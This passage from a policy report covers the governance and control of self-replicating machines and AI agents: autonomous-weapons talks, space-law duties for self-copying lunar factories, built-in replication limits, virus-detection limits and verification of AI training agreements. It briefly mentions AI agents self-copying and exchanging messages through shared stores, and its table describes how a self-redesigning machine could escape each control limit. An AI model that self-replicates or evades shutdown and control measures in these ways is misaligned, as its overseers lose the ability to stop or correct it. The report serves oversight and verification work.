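The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the ban on unpredictable effects essential. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep this ban and the detailed measures for human control, which were still in the July draft. The ICRC also wanted to forbid autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not do.

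China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) had gone further on self-improvement by proposing a ban on weapons with five characteristics: lethality, full autonomy, the lack of any way to stop the weapon once it had started, indiscriminate killing, and "evolution", which meant learning autonomously and gaining abilities beyond what people expected.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that a weapon must have all five characteristics on China's list to fall under the ban. A self-improving weapon with a working off switch would therefore be acceptable, even if its operators would probably notice a dangerous change too late to use the switch. Self-copying isn't on the list.

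These talks would cover only some replicators. The expert group's definition requires a system that combines weapons with other technology, which excludes a factory that builds more factories, even if an army owns it. A worm that a state released in wartime would probably fall outside a treaty about conventional weapons, though the ordinary law of war would still apply to its use.

### A factory launched from Earth

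The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory. Authority in space therefore depends on who carries out an activity and who launched the objects involved, rather than on where the activity takes place.

Suppose a Japanese company launches a self-copying factory from Florida and lands it on the Moon. Four articles of the treaty determine most of what governments must do:

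- Article VI makes Japan responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Japan has to authorise the company's work and keep supervising it.
- Article VII makes launching states liable for damage. The United States is one of them because the launch took place on its territory. Japan is one too if it procured the launch, though lawyers disagree about whether a company's purchase counts.
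- Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control to the state that has the object on its registry.
- Article IX requires states to have due regard for one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination and consult before an activity that might seriously interfere with someone else's.

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state pay for damage on the Earth's surface even if nobody was careless, but for damage in space the victim has to prove fault. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to register the space object. If there are two launching states, they decide together which of them will register it.

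Japan can then order the company to shut the factory down. It can also use its ordinary powers over the company's offices, staff and transmitters in Japan, which may be quicker. If dust from the factory's digging covers a nearby Chinese station's solar panels, China can demand consultations and claim compensation. The treaty also lets countries visit one another's installations on the Moon, with reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but it doesn't let China switch the factory off.

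### A copy that nobody launched

If a factory builds a copy of itself from lunar soil, nobody has launched the copy, so it is unclear whether the rules that depend on a launch apply to it.

*Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space* (Mineiro and Lal, 2014) considers a smaller version of this problem, the legal status of products that a 3D printer makes in orbit. Mineiro and Lal knew of no state that had registered an object made in space. They thought a product could be treated like any other equipment on board as long as it stayed inside a registered spacecraft. Its status is harder to settle once someone releases it. The United States had registered objects released from the International Space Station, all of them built on Earth, and Mineiro and Lal suggested that releasing a product made in orbit could likewise count as launching it from a facility.

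That argument doesn't fit the lunar copy well. It stands on the ground beside its parent and may never travel anywhere. The duties then look like this:

| Rule | Factory launched from Earth | Copy built on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and supervise the activity (Article VI) | Applies to Japan | Applies to Japan while the Japanese company runs the copy |
| Due regard, no harmful contamination, consultation (Article IX) | Applies | Applies, since the rule covers activities, however people obtained the machines |
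| Ownership (Article VIII) | The company's | Probably the company's |
| Jurisdiction through registration (Article VIII) | Japan's | Doubtful, because the rule refers to objects launched into space |
| Duty to register (Registration Convention) | Applies | Doubtful, because the copy has no launch date or launch site |
| Liability for damage (Article VII and Liability Convention) | Applies to the launching states | Doubtful, though parts from Earth strengthen a claim |

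Supervision is the most secure of these duties and may also be the most useful. Japan could require the company to report every copy, ensure that each one can receive a shutdown command, and stop replication at a fixed number. Japan could also voluntarily place copies on its own registry, although other countries might question the legal effect.

Higher closure weakens the supplier's control over growth, and it could also make liability for a copy's damage harder to establish. The treaties count a space object's component parts as part of it. If the factory had 96% closure, 4% of the copy's mass would still be parts launched from Earth, perhaps including the computer that controlled it. A country whose station the copy damaged could argue that a launched component had caused the harm. At 100% closure, the country would have to argue instead that the original factory caused the damage by building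 the copy, which becomes harder to show with each generation.

A sale would add to the confusion. If the Japanese company sold the copy to a foreign buyer, the buyer's government would probably become responsible for supervising it. A launching state would remain liable for the original factory after a sale, but it is doubtful whether the copy has a launching state at all. Mineiro and Lal raise the same question about products made in orbit.

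The Moon Agreement of 1979 would solve part of this problem, because it gives states jurisdiction over their equipment and facilities on the Moon whether or not those were launched. But fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and the United States, China and Russia have not.

### Reaching a machine that no longer obeys

If factories in space double every six months, signal delay is tiny compared with the doubling time, though people often cite it as the reason that machines in space would be hard to control. A command takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so sending one and receiving the reply takes about one six-millionth of a doubling. Even to Mars, a signal takes only up to 22 minutes each way.

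A signal can take 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, and Palisade's simulated outbreak doubled in 53 minutes. A program spreading at that rate through computers on Mars could almost double before anyone on Earth saw the result of a command. Operators on Mars would need defences that worked without waiting for Earth.

A factory is hard to stop once it no longer accepts commands. On Earth, an engineer can usually reach the site within a day and disconnect the power. On the Moon, someone first has to prepare a spacecraft that can land nearby and disable the factory. If preparing and sending it takes two years and the factories double in number every six months, a mission designed to disable ten of them would find 160.

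A Japanese mission could disable Japanese machines with little dispute. An American or Chinese mission would need Japan's consent to disable the registered factory, but it isn't clear whose consent it would need to disable the copies. Governments could avoid the dispute by requiring agreement to emergency access before the first launch, and by requiring the company to place a separate machine on the Moon that can cut the factory's power. How far anyone could trust that machine depends on its design.

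### One body for all three domains

| Domain | Who can act first | Legal ground | Means | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Owners of the computers, then local police | Property, contracts and court orders | Deleting copies, closing accounts, seizing addresses | Copies in a country that won't act, or that break no law |
| Earth's surface, civilian | Police and safety inspectors | Territorial law | Entering the site, cutting power and supplies | Damage across borders, machines on the high seas |
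| Earth's surface, military | The state that owns the weapon | Military command and the law of war | Recalling or disabling it | No outside inspection or binding treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Space | The operator and the state that supervises it | Outer Space Treaty and national licences | Remote shutdown, stopping shipments from Earth | Copies made in space, and no quick way to reach them |

Nobody seems to have proposed a single body to deal with replicators in all three domains. The coalition in MIRI's draft agreement would regulate AI training and research, and the talks in Geneva are limited to weapons. The UN Security Council comes closest to having the necessary powers, since it can declare almost anything a threat to international peace and order states to respond. It could require every country to remove copies of a program or stop sending parts to a lunar factory. But any of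 its five permanent members can veto a decision, and they include the countries most likely to own an advanced replicator.

A single body would be most useful if a replicator crossed from one domain to another, for example if a program spread through office networks and then took over an automated factory. At present, the police might know only about the program and safety inspectors only about the factory. Governments could improve communication between them without creating a new organisation. They could start by adding the regulators of satellites and automated factories to the round-the-clock contact network that cybercrime police already use.

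## Can limits be built in and checked?

A ban, safety threshold or licence for replicators achieves little if the machines can keep running after an order to stop, or if nobody can check that the promised limits are in place. Engineers have proposed several limits for physical replicators, most of which withhold something the machine needs to copy itself. Software is harder to check, because nobody can reliably tell from a program's code alone whether it will copy itself.

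### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began drafting safety rules for molecular machines at a workshop in February 1999. Jacobstein (2006) sets out a later version in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*. He defines an autonomous replicator as a machine that has both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself, and he argues that manufacturers don't need autonomous replicators.

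An earlier version of the guidelines, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, says that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and that developers should discourage evolution, keep audit trails and build in safety mechanisms. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the book, helped draft the guidelines. Bill Joy made a small contribution by suggesting that developers be required to carry insurance.

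The nanotechnologists partly agreed with Joy's call for relinquishment. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Merkle as agreeing that people should relinquish autonomous replicators that can function in a natural environment. He and Freitas also wanted a legal ban on any mechanical replicator that wasn't "inherently safe", meaning designed so that it can't evolve or compete with living things for resources. Unlike Joy, they thought engineers could meet that standard.

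The guidelines are voluntary, and under the 2006 version developers are meant to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. They therefore protect better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

### Instructions that come from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries its own description on a tape. In the broadcast architecture, the operator keeps the description:

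1. A central computer stores the plans and turns them into simple commands.
2. It sends each command to many constructors at once.
3. The constructors carry out the commands as they arrive, without storing the plans.
4. Any new constructors they build depend on the same signal.

In the broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends instructions to all the constructors, and they stop if the operator switches it off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this arrangement with a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Freitas and Merkle chose the broadcast architecture for their own molecular assembler. It makes the constructors simpler, lets the operator quickly switch them to a new product, and leaves them unable to act alone.

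It would also save space on the Moon. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) suggests storing a factory's instructions in rope memory, an old technology that represents data by threading wires through or around magnetic rings. Rope memory is very reliable but holds only 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. A blueprint of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, would fill 400 cubic metres, about the volume of a house.

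The drawback is that everything depends on the central computer. Encryption can stop outsiders from sending false commands, but a person or AI program that took over the computer would control every constructor.

### A cap on generations

Ellery's cap imitates human cells, which lose a little DNA from the ends of their chromosomes each time they divide and stop after about 50 divisions. His machine would use a row of blank memory cells as a counter. Before each round of copying, it would physically remove one memory cell, and its offspring would inherit the shorter row. Ellery considers this more robust than lowering a number in software.

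*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a cap on generations doesn't limit the population unless the number of copies each machine makes per generation is also capped. Ellery's lunar factories would each make two copies per generation, so each would also need a counter for copies. If those counters failed and every factory made three copies, 13 generations would produce 67 million factories instead of 1.6 million. Ellery compares such a failure to cancer, and proposes a stored computer virus that would disable a factory's neural networks if the factory began a third copy.

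He expects the simple counter to be reliable if each factory makes only one copy per generation. This restriction needn't slow growth. If each copy takes three months, 21 generations would produce about 2.1 million factories in five and a quarter years. Factories that make two copies every six months would take six and a half years to reach 1.6 million, because the first copy has to wait for the second before either starts work.

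### Supplied parts and error checks

The "vitamins" that a replicator can't make, like RepRap's motors, can also serve as a safeguard. Freitas and Merkle give the example of gut bacteria engineered so they can't make thymidine, which they need to live. The bacteria survive in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it. For a replicator that might escape, a safer vitamin would be one that doesn't exist in nature.

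Ellery's lunar factories need salt from Earth. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose making them depend on a second supply, from a central operation at the Moon's south pole that would mine tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material. Without these materials, the factories couldn't make motors, tool steel or the cathodes in their vacuum tubes. People could then stop replication by cutting off the supply from either the Earth or the Moon. But Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the factories multiplied, which would give owners a reason to open more mines.

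Error checks prevent faulty copies from running. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint. A new machine repeats the calculation and does not start if the result is different. The Foresight guidelines suggest encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it.

These checks would matter even if copying were extremely accurate. Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ desirable. At that rate, copying a billion-bit blueprint into 1.6 million factories (1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits in total) would probably still produce an error or two.

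A checksum would catch nearly all such errors, but some faults could spread without changing the blueprint. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example from Chris Phoenix in which a badly made robot arm builds other arms with the same defect. Operators would therefore have to inspect the hardware as well as the instructions.

### When the machine can redesign itself

These limits are much weaker if the machine can change its own design.

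| Limit | How a self-redesigning machine could escape it | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Build a memory and record the commands | An operator who refuses to send commands for building a memory |
| Generation cap | Lengthen the counter or leave it out of new copies | A supplied part that every copy needs |
| Supplied parts | Find a substitute or learn to make the part | Several unrelated supplied parts |
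| Error checks | Calculate a new checksum or remove the check | A check inside a part that the machine can't make |

Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the connections in the factories' neural networks so that the factories cannot learn while they work. The factories could receive messages but not send any to one another. However, no two printed circuits are exactly alike, so each network might need adjustment after manufacture, which requires a limited form of the learning that Ellery and Eiben want to prevent.

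They doubt that people could keep full control of machines while allowing them to learn and evolve, and they consider partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an "illusion of control". That seems too pessimistic if several limits work independently, but it is a fair warning against trusting any single limit.

Combining two of the limits would help. The owner could keep a secret signing key on Earth and require every factory to contain a chip that the factory can't make. The chip would run only blueprints signed with that key. A factory could still design improvements, but couldn't use them until a person had approved and signed the new blueprint. This would work only while the factory needed chips from Earth, so its owner would have to give up 100% closure.

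### Why no program can detect every virus

Signatures show who approved a program, but not whether it is safe. Cohen (1984) showed that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads by putting copies of itself into other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that correctly classifies every program.
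2. Somebody writes a program called CV that runs D on CV itself. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing.
3. If D's answer is "virus", CV never spreads, so D is wrong.
4. If D's answer is "harmless", CV spreads, so D is wrong again.
5. Therefore no such detector can exist.

The argument also applies to AI agents if copying to another computer takes the place of infection.

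Useful detectors are still possible despite the proof. A scanner can recognise known viruses and be right about almost every program people use. It can also block every program it can't clear, which prevents infections but causes false alarms. Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular program never copies itself, especially if they wrote it to make that easy to prove.

AI models are especially hard to inspect because nobody can read their weights as instructions. An agent can also write new code after the inspection.

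### Controlling access

Cohen (1987) reports in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. The 1984 version lists three kinds of system that might be protected: those that limit sharing and how far information can travel, those that share nothing, and those that can't run general programs. Cohen thought only the first was practical.

The limit on travel matters because programs can spread indirectly. If computer A can send files to B, and B can send them to C, a virus on A can reach C. OpenAI's agents similarly exchanged messages through their shared package store.

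Limits on access, such as least privilege, don't require anyone to predict what a program will do. Testers can try to get past these limits before running the program, although they may miss a flaw.

Peterson and colleagues favour capability-based security, which builds such limits into a computer's basic software. They say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of systems on less secure foundations. They suggest replacing these gradually, much as building codes require earthquake reinforcement when owners renovate.

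### Checking limits on AI development

Training a large model requires many specialised chips, so governments could check compliance with an AI agreement by monitoring those chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested under pressure.

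| Check | What it could show | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has each AI chip | Manufacturers' sales records and export licences | A shared international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Company audits and satellite estimates of large sites | Inspectors with a treaty right to enter |
| Training reports | Which large models developers are training | An EU duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP | Independent confirmation of the figures |
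| Attestation | Which chip is responding and what basic software it runs | Support in Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 of 2022 | Proof of what the chip has been training |

A register of the most advanced chips is feasible because few companies can make them. These companies would record each chip when it left the factory, and owners would report every sale. Inspectors could check a random sample. If a country declared 100,000 chips but 1,000 were missing, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The register would be less useful for chips that smugglers had moved before it began.

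Losing track of 1,000 H100 chips would be serious because, at 40% of their rated speed, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about 29 days. They would need only one or two megawatts of power, so someone looking at satellite images might not be able to tell the site from an ordinary factory.

Attestation could help inspectors check what the declared chips are doing. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign a report that includes the number and describes its software. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

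Current reports don't show how much training a chip has done. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later have to produce records of a training run that accounted for the fingerprints, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run.

Small groups of chips are harder to cover. MIRI's draft would move any group more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but less than three weeks to reach 10²², the level at which the draft starts to require approval. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in less than seven months. The permitted number of chips would therefore have to fall over time.

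### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they measure on site, and use seals and cameras between visits. A chip register could work in much the same way. Inspectors can count advanced chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive plants. Peterson and colleagues note that satellites help monitor nuclear activity because the sites are relatively large, and the same is true of the biggest data centres.

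The comparison fails once a model exists. If someone steals uranium, some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a compressed 26B model would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also doesn't fall by two-thirds every year.

Controlling raw materials is also a poor way to limit many physical replicators. Jacobstein contrasts fissionable material with carbon, which mature nanotechnology could use and anyone can obtain. If replicators needed a part supplied from outside, inspectors could track that part, which would be scarcer.

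### Small models in people's homes

Baker and colleagues considered only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Such a scheme would not cover the TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment, but it might cover the training of the models that run on them. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to require approval under MIRI's draft.

Altering a published model takes much less computing power. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens would take less than four hours on one H100 GPU. Inspectors could not realistically find every such run.

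Looking for copies in people's homes would also threaten privacy. Peterson and colleagues discuss three kinds of monitoring. In the first, governments watch everyone, which invites abuse. In the second, the public also watches the government, which would check abuse but destroy privacy. In the third, automatic monitors reveal nothing to people unless a condition agreed in advance occurs. A home router, for example, could look for the constant traffic between computers sharing a model and alert the owner only if it found some.

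Such a system would be difficult to build, and a government could later remove its protections. Peterson and colleagues cite Thinthread, an American surveillance programme that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. For household devices, blocking unauthorised software and quarantining infected machines look more practical than inspecting every model.

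### Factories and computers on the Moon

Inspectors could best examine a lunar factory before launch, when they could check its generation counter, test its shutdown command and confirm that it rejected unsigned blueprints. After launch, they could count factories from orbit, since existing lunar cameras can photograph objects about a metre across. If the number of factories tripled every six months, each monthly count would be about 20% higher than the last. Finding more factories than the permit allowed would be strong evidence of a violation, though inspectors could miss any hidden underground.

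Accounting like that used for nuclear material could help. If each new factory needed a known amount of salt from Earth, inspectors could compare deliveries with the number of factories. Too many factories for the salt delivered would suggest that they were getting salt elsewhere or no longer needed it. The comparison would not reveal a design change that left the number of factories and their use of salt the same.

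A chip register would cover computers sent from Earth but not ones made on the Moon. Ellery's vacuum-tube computers would be far too slow to train a modern AI model, so this gap would matter only once a lunar industry could make advanced chips. Even then, a large computer there would need a lot of power and give off heat that an infrared camera might detect.

Attestation could reveal if someone had secretly moved a registered chip to the Moon. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so a chip on the Moon couldn't reply quickly enough to pass for one on Earth. The same test couldn't confirm that a chip was on the Moon, because its owner could keep it on Earth and delay its replies.
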